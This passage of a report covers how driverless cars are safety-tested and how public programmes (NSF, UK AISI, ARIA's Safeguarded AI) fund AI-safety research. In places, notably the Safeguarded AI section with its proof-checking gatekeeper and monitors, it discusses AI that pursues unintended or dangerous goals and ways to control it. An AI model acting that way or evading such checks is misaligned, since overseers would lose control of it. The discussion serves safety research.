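The concrete case is easy because the car only has to slow by 70 km/h within 200 metres of closing distance, which takes braking of less than 1 m/s². In the worst combination of values within the ranges, the car is doing 130 km/h when a stationary jam appears 50 metres ahead. It would have to brake at 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road. No driver could avoid that crash, so the testers also need a rule for deciding which crashes count as failures.

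Form's example has ten such quantities. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take ten billion tests, or more than 300 years at one test a second. PEGASUS therefore uses software to vary the values in simulation and search for critical cases. Engineers repeat selected cases on a test track, partly to check the simulator, and then drive on public roads to look for surprises, which they add to the scenario database.

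They judge coverage by comparing their tests with the scenarios and ranges in that database, which draws on test drives, accident records and expert knowledge. This shows how thoroughly they have tested the situations they know about, but *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes coverage as an open challenge even for those. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) cites work by Amersbach and Winner showing that statistical confidence would require more scenarios than anyone can compute. It also calls PEGASUS's six-layer description of a driving environment the most widely adopted of its kind. The layers run from the shape of the road to moving objects, weather and digital information.

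### From the motorway to ISO 34502

Two more German projects built on PEGASUS. SET Level developed simulation tools from 2019 to 2022, and VVM extended the method to city traffic from 2019 to 2023. VVM had a budget of €47 million and 23 partners at the start, according to *Next development step for safety assessment of L4/5 vehicles within PEGASUS-Family* (Galbas, 2020).

VVM researchers tried to find out why situations become dangerous. In one example, a parked vehicle hides a cyclist at a T-junction. They drew the suspected causes as a graph, then compared simulated or recorded traffic with and without the obstruction, using measures such as the time left before a collision. They planned to continue until they could explain all the dangerous patterns in their data.

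Galbas, an engineer at Bosch, argued that the number of such patterns must be finite because people manage to drive safely. That is a weak guarantee for a machine, which can fail in situations that people handle easily. Boeing's taxiing network, TaxiNet, went off course because of the aircraft's own shadow, which a list of human difficulties could easily omit.

Japan proposed ISO 34502, the international standard for testing automated driving through scenarios, and led the work on it. METI, Japan's economics ministry, says in *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) that the drafters used results from its SAKURA project. German research also contributed. METI (2021) reported that SAKURA worked with the PEGASUS family of projects, and Neurohr (2023), in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, listed the standard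 among the uses of VVM's criticality analysis. The standard itself, ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), has an annex on that analysis.

So two governments' research made its way into a standard within about seven years of the start of PEGASUS, although the standard covers only limited-access highways. Germany's aerospace centre, DLR, was a partner in VVM. DLR's *New development standard for safe automated driving* (2023) called VVM's approach for cities the first standard of its kind, but also said, more accurately, that the approach could help to set global standards once authorities approved it.

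### A formula for following distance

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, came closest to giving the industry a formal rule. In 2017 its researchers Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that define when a car is dangerously close to others and how it must respond. They designed the rules so that no collision occurs if every car obeys them. If a collision does occur, the formulas identify who broke a rule.

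For a car at speed v behind another at speed w, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time of the car behind, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, and b is the braking it guarantees afterwards. B is the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. The first three terms are the rule that Selvaraj and colleagues proved for the stopping car, with ρ in place of T. The last term subtracts the distance in which the front car could stop.

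Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 5 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The car behind must then keep a distance of 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. If its designer assumes that the front car will never brake harder than 6 m/s², the formula gives only 21 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the cars will collide, even though the designer applied the formula correctly.

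Choosing B means making a judgement about how other people drive, so the industry wrote a standard about such choices. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, sets out which assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front may brake. It leaves the numbers to developers and regulators. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, had offered RSS as a starting point, but the standard does not require anyone to use it.

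Public standards research now also uses RSS. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) turns situations from the Japanese-led standard, such as a dangerous cut-in, into logical formulas that use the RSS distance, so that a computer can check whether a recorded drive contains such a situation. But Mobileye developed RSS as a commercial project, even though publicly funded researchers had been proving theorems about very similar inequalities for years.

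### Safety cases and crash rates

A company that wants to remove the driver has to combine many kinds of evidence, often in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL published in 2020, lists what such an argument for an autonomous vehicle must address, including sensor faults, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. The standard allows proofs as evidence but doesn't require them, and it sets no pass mark for road tests.

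This flexibility suits a technology that nobody can fully specify, but it makes the result depend on how hard the assessors look for gaps. Outsiders can seldom check the result. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that companies had been reluctant to share their safety cases, or even the format, until the self-driving truck company Aurora published its framework. A framework shows which claims the company intends to support, but outsiders would also need the evidence to judge whether it has supported them.

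Crash rates are easier for outsiders to judge. In 2025 Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year, with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They calculated the human rates from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven, left out motorways, and adjusted for unreported injuries and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, although that figure is based on a handful of cases.

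Waymo's own employees did the comparison, and the adjustments are debatable, but plausible errors in the benchmark could not account for differences this large. The mileage was too small to support conclusions about deaths, which would require several times as many miles. Waymo had passed 127 million miles by September 2025.

Injury statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The school district there had counted about 20 cases, none of which injured a child, so they did not affect the injury rate. Engineers can state the rule against passing a stopped school bus precisely, and a monitor could in principle have enforced it if the car had recognised the bus and its signals.

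### "Sees every pedestrian"

Proofs about cars generally assume that last condition. RSS takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given, and the analysis of Alice assumed that the van's estimate of its own position was correct. To prove that a camera system detects every pedestrian, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of the images that contain one. That definition would have to cover a child half hidden by a parked van and a person pushing a bicycle at night, but exclude a photograph of a person printed on the side of a bus. Anyone who could write it would already have a perfect detector. The neural-network verification competitions avoid this problem by considering only slight changes to an image whose content people already know.

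ISO 34502 shows what engineers do instead. One of its sample objectives is that the perception system should pass on a wrongly perceived object less than once in a given number of hours. This requirement is precise, but only testing can support it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that errors occur less than once in 10,000 hours, a company would need about 30,000 hours without an error, and someone would have to establish what was actually on the road throughout. The standard also lists physical causes of bad perception, such as reflected light, but it sets aside the limits of the learning algorithm itself, on the ground that methods which start from the system can analyse them better.

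Mobileye's researchers also took a statistical approach, proposing separate sensing systems whose mistakes are independent. If two systems each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, both will miss the same one only once in 100 million encounters. The calculation fails when a single cause, such as heavy rain, makes both systems fail at once, and showing that this is rare again requires data.

### What carmakers took from verification research

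Defenders of verification research can argue that counting proofs understates its influence, because testing tools use some of its ideas. The clearest example is falsification, in which a program searches for a run that breaks a requirement. Researchers in temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen over time, worked out how to turn a requirement into a score that measures how close a run came to breaking it. For the stopping car, the score could be the smallest distance to the wall during the run. An optimiser then changes the starting speed, the road grip or the driver's commands to lower the score, and a negative score means it has found a crash. The method needs no proof and works on a simulator whose equations nobody can write out.

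In 2013 Toyota engineers and university researchers (Jin, Donzé, Deshmukh and Seshia) used falsification to work out which requirements an engine model satisfied, and found a bug in a prototype controller for a diesel engine's air supply. Toyota's researchers also published engine-control problems that became standard tests in ARCH-COMP. This work involved engines and a prototype, so it isn't evidence that carmakers routinely use falsification on self-driving software.

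Scenario testing also owes something to verification, partly to its commercial use. ISO 34502 has an annex on constrained random testing, in which a program generates random situations within set limits to look for unknown dangers. Chip designers had long used this technique. Yoav Hollander, who created a language for testing chips this way, later founded Foretellix, which sells testing software for automated driving. Foretellix's *How to write AV scenarios (and some notes about Pegasus)* (2018) discussed how to describe scenarios in a common format and noted that PEGASUS was backing one such format, OpenSCENARIO, as a standard.

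The German projects had a more direct connection with research on proofs. One of PEGASUS's subcontractors was OFFIS, a computing institute in Oldenburg whose board included Werner Damm, who led the AVACS verification centre. VVM later adopted "contracts", a familiar technique in formal verification in which a component is guaranteed to behave in certain ways if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. Galbas wanted them so that a carmaker could replace a supplier's part without repeating every test. Waymo's engineers also knew the German work. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) cites PEGASUS and VVM as well as ISO 34502 and IEEE 2846, but the citations do not show that Waymo adopted any particular part of their methods.

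Better evidence comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving company that grew out of MIT. Wongpiromsarn, who had helped analyse Alice, later joined the company. In 2019 Censi, Wongpiromsarn and other nuTonomy researchers described "rulebooks", which rank a car's driving rules by priority and give each one a formula for how badly a planned path would break it. If every available path breaks some rule, the car can choose to cross a lane marking to avoid hitting a person. They wrote that nuTonomy used rulebooks on its own cars, which meets the definition of transfer to a company's routine work. To use a rulebook, the company has to write down what it wants the car to do, but this does not prove that the car is safe.

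## Two grant programmes for AI safety: the NSF's and the UK's

Designers of a self-driving car can write a rulebook because they know roughly what the car will encounter on the road, but chatbot developers have no comparable list of situations. In 2023 the NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme on the safety of machines that learn, from robots to chatbots. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, launched the Alignment Project. Both programmes were open calls that combined public and private money, and neither was accepting applications by August 2026.

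### What the NSF asked for

The NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two yearly rounds, with about nine awards in each. A small project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and a large one up to $1.5 million over four. The yearly budget was about a third of what the NSF then planned to spend on cyber-physical systems.

The NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, and Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of its grants. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million, a quarter of the programme's planned total. The NSF alone chose the projects and made the awards, though both partners could observe its merit review and read the proposals and the reviewers' unsigned comments. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

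The NSF conceded in the call that it might be impossible to guarantee that a learned component is safe for every input. Researchers could instead test a system on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. The NSF also wanted ways to look inside a trained model for behaviour that external testing would miss. Its examples of failure included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", one of the main worries in alignment research.

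Every proposal needed four sections, and the NSF returned any proposal that lacked one without review:

- "Components" described the parts of the system that learn and explained why they suited it.
- "Rationale" explained in plain language what safety meant for the whole system and why it mattered there.
- "Safety Plan" listed the environmental assumptions and the techniques for finding out how far the system had the required safety properties.
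- "Validation" explained how the team would test those techniques in simulation, on prototypes and on actual systems. Large projects had to experiment on a real learning-enabled system.

A team working on the stopping car could easily fill in these sections. The component is the network that finds the wall, the safety property is that the car stops in time, and the assumptions cover road grip and lighting. A team working on a chatbot would struggle with the assumptions, which would have to cover everything users might type.

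The NSF ruled out projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy. It also excluded research on securing learning systems against adversaries, perhaps because it already had a separate programme for computer security. But an accident or an attack can expose the same weakness. A project on the shadow that misled Boeing's taxiing network would have qualified, while one on a false line painted on the runway to mislead it would not. The exclusion probably also covered prompts that users write to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, which are a large part of the practical safety problem for language models.

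### Mostly robots, vehicles and power grids

In the first round, the NSF slightly exceeded its plan and gave 11 projects a total of $10.9 million. Its short descriptions of the projects allow a rough test of whether the money went to the researchers it had already been funding through the Cyber-Physical Systems programme.

| Main subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | 7 | Princeton; Virginia Tech with Berkeley; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska–Lincoln with Augusta |
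| General methods for machine learning | 2 | Wisconsin–Madison; Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |

By this count, nearly two-thirds of the projects continued the work of the cyber-physical systems community. The classification takes some judgement. One of the Pennsylvania projects combines formal methods and robotics with the theory of machine learning, and counting it as a general method would still leave six of the 11 in the first group. A project's subject is also only a rough guide to its researchers' earlier work, although both Pennsylvania teams came from the university's robotics laboratory.

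The second round, which had a January 2024 deadline, is harder to trace. One of its grants went to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, an aerospace engineering professor at Georgia Tech who specialises in control theory and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). The NSF's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, which runs until September 2027, also draws on control theory and formal methods. It fits the pattern of the first round, but one award is little evidence about the rest.

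The pattern could have innocent explanations. The call came out three months after ChatGPT, when few professors had a research programme on systems like it, while control engineers already had robots to experiment on. The four sections also match the way verification researchers describe their work. Reviewers may also have preferred familiar subjects, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the rejected proposals.

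Open Philanthropy had classed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, but only two of the 11 projects were mainly about generative AI. The donors had no vote on projects, which protected merit review from their influence but also prevented them from correcting this balance. They had more opportunity to shape the call for proposals, which the NSF described as building on the partners' joint goals.

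### A robot that slips, and a new kind of Simplex

One of the Pennsylvania projects, described in Mallon (2023), *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, tries to connect a robot's design with what happens after its release. During design, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas plan to train the robot for problems they can predict, for example by randomly varying its surroundings or searching for the worst conditions they expect. Once in use, the robot should detect when it has met something outside its training, then balance staying safe against learning more about it. What it learns goes into the next design.

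Matni and Pappas also want to measure how much each piece of data contributes to safety. A four-legged robot learns little from another hour of walking on flat ground, but it can learn a lot about how to avoid slipping from a single slip on a patch of oil. They planned to test the method in a search-and-rescue exercise on unpredictable terrain, and Matni said he was willing to lose a few robots to collect the data. Developers of powerful AI systems would like to learn from failures this way too, but only if the early failures do little damage.

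The project at Illinois and South Carolina extends the Simplex architecture. In the original design, engineers build the backup controller for a machine whose behaviour they know in advance. The new version, "Data-enabled Simplex", should let a machine adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. The "guaranteed tubes" in the project's title are regions around the planned path that the machine provably stays inside. For the stopping car, the tube would limit how far the real car can be from its predicted position. A tube calculated for dry road is no longer valid on ice, so a car that learns has to detect the change and calculate a wider tube before it runs out of room to stop.

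These descriptions cover plans, and it is too early to expect complete results. A three-year grant that began in late 2023 would end in late 2026, and the researchers then have 120 days to submit their public account. The larger grants could run a year longer.

The NSF has since archived the programme. It had only ever announced two rounds, so this was not a cancellation, but the programme has no obvious successor. A researcher with a similar idea can apply to a general call such as Future CoRe, where the proposal competes with other computing research and does not need a safety plan.

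The NSF's test of the programme's success was whether developers of future systems could explain informally why a system is safe in unpredictable surroundings, and support that explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets a precise specification. Reports from grant holders cannot show whether this has happened, because it depends on what other people build years later.

### Eight hundred applications to the Alignment Project

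AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. The UK government's official call, *The Alignment Project*, put two questions first: how developers can stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even when it is trying to, and how they can design systems that do not try. Researchers in any country could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI welcomed people new to the subject. Companies could apply too, but private funders might buy shares in them instead of giving a grant.

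The first funders included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders (UKRI and ARIA), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funders joined in February 2026, and total funding rose to £27 million.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. If the whole fund went to these projects, the average grant was around £450,000.

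The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (clear results that meet a real need) and the team's capacity to do the work. A proposal had to pass all five, so excellent science could not make up for a vague account of its use. The NSF's two general criteria are broader, but a proposal must also satisfy both. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, reviewers also judged the four compulsory sections.

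AISI rejected about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications at the first stage, when its own research staff judged short expressions of interest. The published timetable allowed only a week for this, from 10 to 17 September. That is very little time to judge an unfamiliar idea from economics or physics, though it may be enough to discard proposals unrelated to alignment. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, whereas the NSF sends every applicant the reviews.

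Shortlisted applicants got much more help than the NSF offers. AISI gave each of them a "research sponsor", who spent three or four weeks helping improve the method, the plan, the budget and the explanation of how the work would make AI safer. A panel then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel so they could not argue for proposals they had helped write.

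This support is especially useful to newcomers, such as an economist who may have a good theory of incentives but not know which alignment problem it could help with. The drawback is that the sponsors came from the same staff who had drawn up the shortlist, so AISI's view of the field influenced both which ideas survived and how they developed. This makes a sponsor a little like a DARPA programme manager. AISI's payment system is also a little like DARPA's, in that it pays monthly and in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones.

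### From web data to the economics of forgetting

The 60 projects come from fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. AISI picked out three to show the range.

The non-profit LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system intended to be safe by construction. It tracks where web data came from and how reliable it is, so that the model can distinguish fact from opinion. One component proposes hypotheses and a verifier checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The verifier is itself a trained model, so its approval is much weaker evidence than a computer-checked proof.

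The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that produce a good result even when participants have their own aims. They also study "memory design". Developers can build an AI system that forgets a conversation on request, which a human employee cannot do. This gives developers a way to influence the system's behaviour that ordinary economics does not cover.

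At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers can produce good models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Their method's behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If this still holds for large models, developers might be able to steer training away from unwanted solutions.

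In statements published by the UK AI Security Institute, two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised its search for "provable guarantees". None of the three examples is a proof about a finished AI system, although the Stanford work aims at a mathematical prediction about training. Unlike the NSF, the UK programme did not require applicants to write down their assumptions about a system's environment. This probably made the call more attractive to economists and cognitive scientists, but it will make the results harder to compare.

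LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI's rules required it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the board's job was to guide the project's direction, not to choose winners. But with so few senior researchers, the field will have trouble finding advisers who do not also need funding. The neural-network verification competitions have the same difficulty finding organisers without conflicts of interest.

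There is little to say yet about results. AISI announced the grants in February 2026 and recommended that projects last six months to two years, so many should still be running in 2027.

### The second round that did not open

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published with the February awards, said a second round was due to open that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's website for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. It gave no reason, but said the institute expected to run further academic grant programmes.

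Staff departures are a plausible cause. In June 2026 several members of the AISI team that had run the Alignment Project founded a non-profit called Resolution. They included Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led the project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. More of the alignment team planned to follow. Without these people, it would be hard to repeat a grant programme in which staff read 800 applications and coach 100 applicants.

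The evidence for this is circumstantial, and AISI may have had other reasons, such as a change of priorities. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to California. He described no dispute, called AISI his favourite job so far and said he would remain an adviser. Regular turnover is part of DARPA's model, but the Alignment Project lost some of its leaders less than a year after it opened.

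In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI, more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. The Treasury said the money would pay for research, technical standards and the testing of new AI systems. That could include grants to outside alignment researchers, but the Treasury did not promise any.

Twelve days earlier, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had said that details of support for "AI verification" would follow in the coming months. The government uses this term for checking claims about how a company developed and tested its AI system. This is closer to auditing than to formal verification, and an inspector could do it usefully without proving anything about the model.

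The UK government has increased its spending on AI safety but has not yet replaced the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) earlier programmes were narrower. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered at most £200,000 per project, according to AISI's *Grants*. An economist who had prepared an alignment proposal for the summer of 2026 would have had to apply elsewhere, probably to a private funder.

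### $160 million for one organisation

In July 2026, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported a grant from the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which had also helped pay for the NSF's programme. Of the total, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in only six weeks. At the exchange rate of early 2026, the certain part alone was about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million.

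The founders want to know in advance, with more confidence than testing can give, that an AI system which behaves well in training will also behave well on long tasks in the real world. One of their aims is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems showing that a training method makes the chance of unsafe behaviour acceptably low if developers use enough data and train for long enough.

Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to do so. It plans instead to make assumptions about how training works, prove theorems from them, and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. The founders accept that the assumptions may not strictly hold, in which case the theorems, like the braking proof on ice, would not guarantee how the real system behaves.

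Resolution also plans to use AI systems heavily for both proofs and experiments. The founders argue that theory makes this safer because proofs help filter out false progress, but they are not confident that automation will succeed in time. Some colleagues worry that research on automation could make AI more capable in general. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, one of the researchers who later joined guessed that the organisation would avoid such work. The team still did not want its arrival to count as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

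The case for one large organisation is similar to the case for AVACS, the German verification centre. People with different methods meet often and can fill the gaps in one another's work. Resolution's founders expect that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only a handful of times before then. A large organisation can also afford the security that AI companies may require before they share their best models.

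If the founders have misjudged the problem, however, a great deal of money will go to the wrong research. They have tried to reduce this risk by giving several research directors their own areas and the freedom to hire. They also admit that they may take experienced people from other groups, and they do not plan to train researchers who still need much mentoring. The Alignment Project, by contrast, funded 60 teams, some from fields that had done little work on alignment. A sensible funder would want both kinds of programme, but in Britain the open one has stopped, at least for now. Resolution's small budget for grants to outsiders is unlikely to fill the gap.

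The balance between public and private money changed quickly. When the Alignment Project launched, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which is Transformer's main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The article put the new British fund at $20 million, more than the field's biggest philanthropic funder had spent on such grants in a year. A year later, the same funder committed $160 million to one organisation, Resolution, about 13 times its 2024 total. The funder's chief executive called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

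### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed, but the government did not announce how much each gave, so the public share of the fund is unclear.

There is a good case for accepting it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argued that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models, while outsiders can explore ideas that do not fit any company's plans. Such ideas would be especially valuable if today's methods stop working on more capable systems. Irving similarly thought that safety work inside the companies covered too narrow a range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Research by economists on how AI systems forget is well outside that range.

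The timing of OpenAI's grant also limited its influence. AISI had closed applications five months before the announcement, and experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals. OpenAI said its money let AISI fund more projects that had already passed review, without affecting the existing selection process or creating a new one. If so, the company could not have steered applicants towards its own interests in that round.

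AISI's rules arguably gave funders more influence than OpenAI's statement suggests. Under those rules, "certain funders" might score proposals by additional methods, and limits on publication would depend on the project and its funder. The Alignment Project also receives a free licence to use the results, which it can pass on to others, in principle including the companies that fund it. The NSF had a clearer safeguard, since it let its donors watch the review but gave them no say in the awards.

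Researchers may also avoid subjects that would embarrass a funder. None of AISI's three examples investigates faults in a particular company's product, but three projects out of 60 are weak evidence, and theorists would probably have chosen abstract subjects anyway. Still, when companies supply much of the money for an open call, it is awkward to propose studying how their own safety training fails. AISI also tests leading developers' models, so it has a reason to stay somewhat independent of them. To judge how independent it has been, outsiders would need to know which funder paid for each project and whether any company's scoring changed a decision.

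Britain has since gone further in this direction. The October plan includes £100 million of public money for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they encourage the laboratory to build its methods around the two companies' products, which could make it hard to switch later.

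Philanthropic money does not fully avoid the problem either. Resolution's founders stayed outside the AI companies partly so that they could speak out if alignment proved too difficult. Yet they hope to raise larger sums, and they expect much of the new philanthropic money for AI safety to come from the OpenAI Foundation and people who became rich through Anthropic's stock-market listing.

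## Safeguarded AI: a verification programme that changed course

ARIA, Britain's counterpart to DARPA, has made the most direct attempt to apply verified autonomy to advanced AI. In 2024 it started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to show that a powerful AI system could run something like an electricity grid under a mathematical limit on the harm it might cause. By May 2026 ARIA had cancelled the programme's machine-learning part, dropped the planned demonstrations on physical systems and turned to software security.

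### From a model of the world to a checked proof

Dalrymple (2024) wrote *Safeguarded AI* as the programme's first director. The plan began with the weakness of ordinary AI testing. Evaluators put a finite set of questions to a model, or skilled users try to provoke it into bad behaviour. Any problem they find is real, but if they find none, they learn little about the prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee for every plausible starting condition, much as the stopping-car proof covers every speed and distance.

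His design has four steps. The example used here, balancing an electricity grid, is one of his suggested applications, but the numbers are invented.

Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid, which AI systems help draft. The model has to represent unknowns that have probabilities, such as how far tomorrow's demand will differ from the forecast, and unknowns that have only a range, such as how long a damaged cable will take to repair. Suppose a fault leads to a blackout with probability 1 in 100,000 if the repair takes an hour, and 1 in 20,000 if it takes six. If nobody can say which repair time is more likely, the guarantee has to use 1 in 20,000.

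The second step is a specification that limits the probability of harm. If H is the event that the AI causes harm, and e stands for any environment the model allows, the requirement is

P(H in e) ≤ p, for every e.

Dalrymple proposed to count only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose that, in 1,000 equally likely winters, there would be 20 blackouts without the AI and five with it in charge. If four of those five would have happened anyway, only the fifth counts, so the AI causes harm about once in 1,000 winters. With the limit p set at 1 in 10,000, the AI fails the test, even though it would prevent 16 blackouts. People have to decide whether it should fail, because mathematics can't settle that.

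Next, an AI system trains a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. It delivers the proof as a certificate, which is evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. In the stopping-car proof, the inequality d ≥ v²/(2b) serves as the certificate.

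Finally, a "gatekeeper" lets the controller act only if the certificate passes. A small, formally verified program checks the certificate. If the check fails, the AI gets a counterexample or an error message and tries again. Once the controller is running, monitors compare the incoming data with the model, and a backup can take over, as in the Simplex architecture.

This arrangement is attractive for alignment because the check does not depend on the AI's motives. A system that wanted to cause a blackout would still have to produce a valid proof that it wouldn't. But people would have to trust the model and the specification, which AI systems help to write. Dalrymple also loosened the standard of proof after the first version of his plan. He decided to accept some risk estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, and so can be wrong when used, provided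 that the training included a search for worst cases.

### Can the world be modelled, and who sets the limit?

Dalrymple gave each part of the programme an objection to answer.

| Part | Objection | Planned answer | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Software that lets experts model their own systems | Expanded |
| Machine learning | An AI that met such a specification could not compete | A verified controller that beats unverified ones in simulation | Cancelled |
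| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that keeps one in service | Redirected to cybersecurity |

He replied to the first objection that nobody needs to model the whole world. The programme would supply a common language for models, and experts would use it to describe the part of the world that matters for one task. People would audit each model, and the monitors would raise an alarm if reality did not match it.

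He also conceded part of the objection by restricting the early applications to areas where the science was well understood, the quantities were measurable, and small differences at the start would not swamp the outcome. A power grid meets these conditions fairly well, but a chatbot that advises millions of people does not, because no accepted theory predicts what they will do with the advice. The design was therefore a plan for using advanced AI safely in certain jobs, not for making a general assistant safe.

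The second difficulty is who writes the specification. Dalrymple saw a substantial risk that specifications might not reflect everyone they affect. He planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists to develop ways for different groups to agree on acceptable risks and decide whether a system should be released at all. This is a sensible response to disagreement, but it does less to address harms that no one involved thinks of. The faulty geofence specification in HACMS, for instance, did not come from a conflict of values.

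Dalrymple also hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In his simplified game-theory model, they would have reason to cooperate if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. He guessed that people expected 30 years and 3 per cent, and that a successful programme could change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. These figures are assumptions, but they explain why he put so much weight on a convincing demonstration.

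### "What if we just stop it right now?"

ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the programme, for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select none of them. According to ARIA's interview with him, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), the agency's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive, Ilan Gur, agreed.

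His reason was the speed of ordinary AI progress. The last four or five leading models had each been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluation group METR showed the same trend. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills he had planned to pay a special team to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools so those models would have better software for writing and checking proofs.

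The applications changed a few months later, when ARIA announced in an update to its *Safeguarded AI* web page that it would not open the planned second phase for physical systems. Its reason was that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original demonstrations were meant to offer a safer alternative to giving the public direct access to powerful models, but companies were already selling that access. Projects under way could finish. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

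Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as director. Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely". The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

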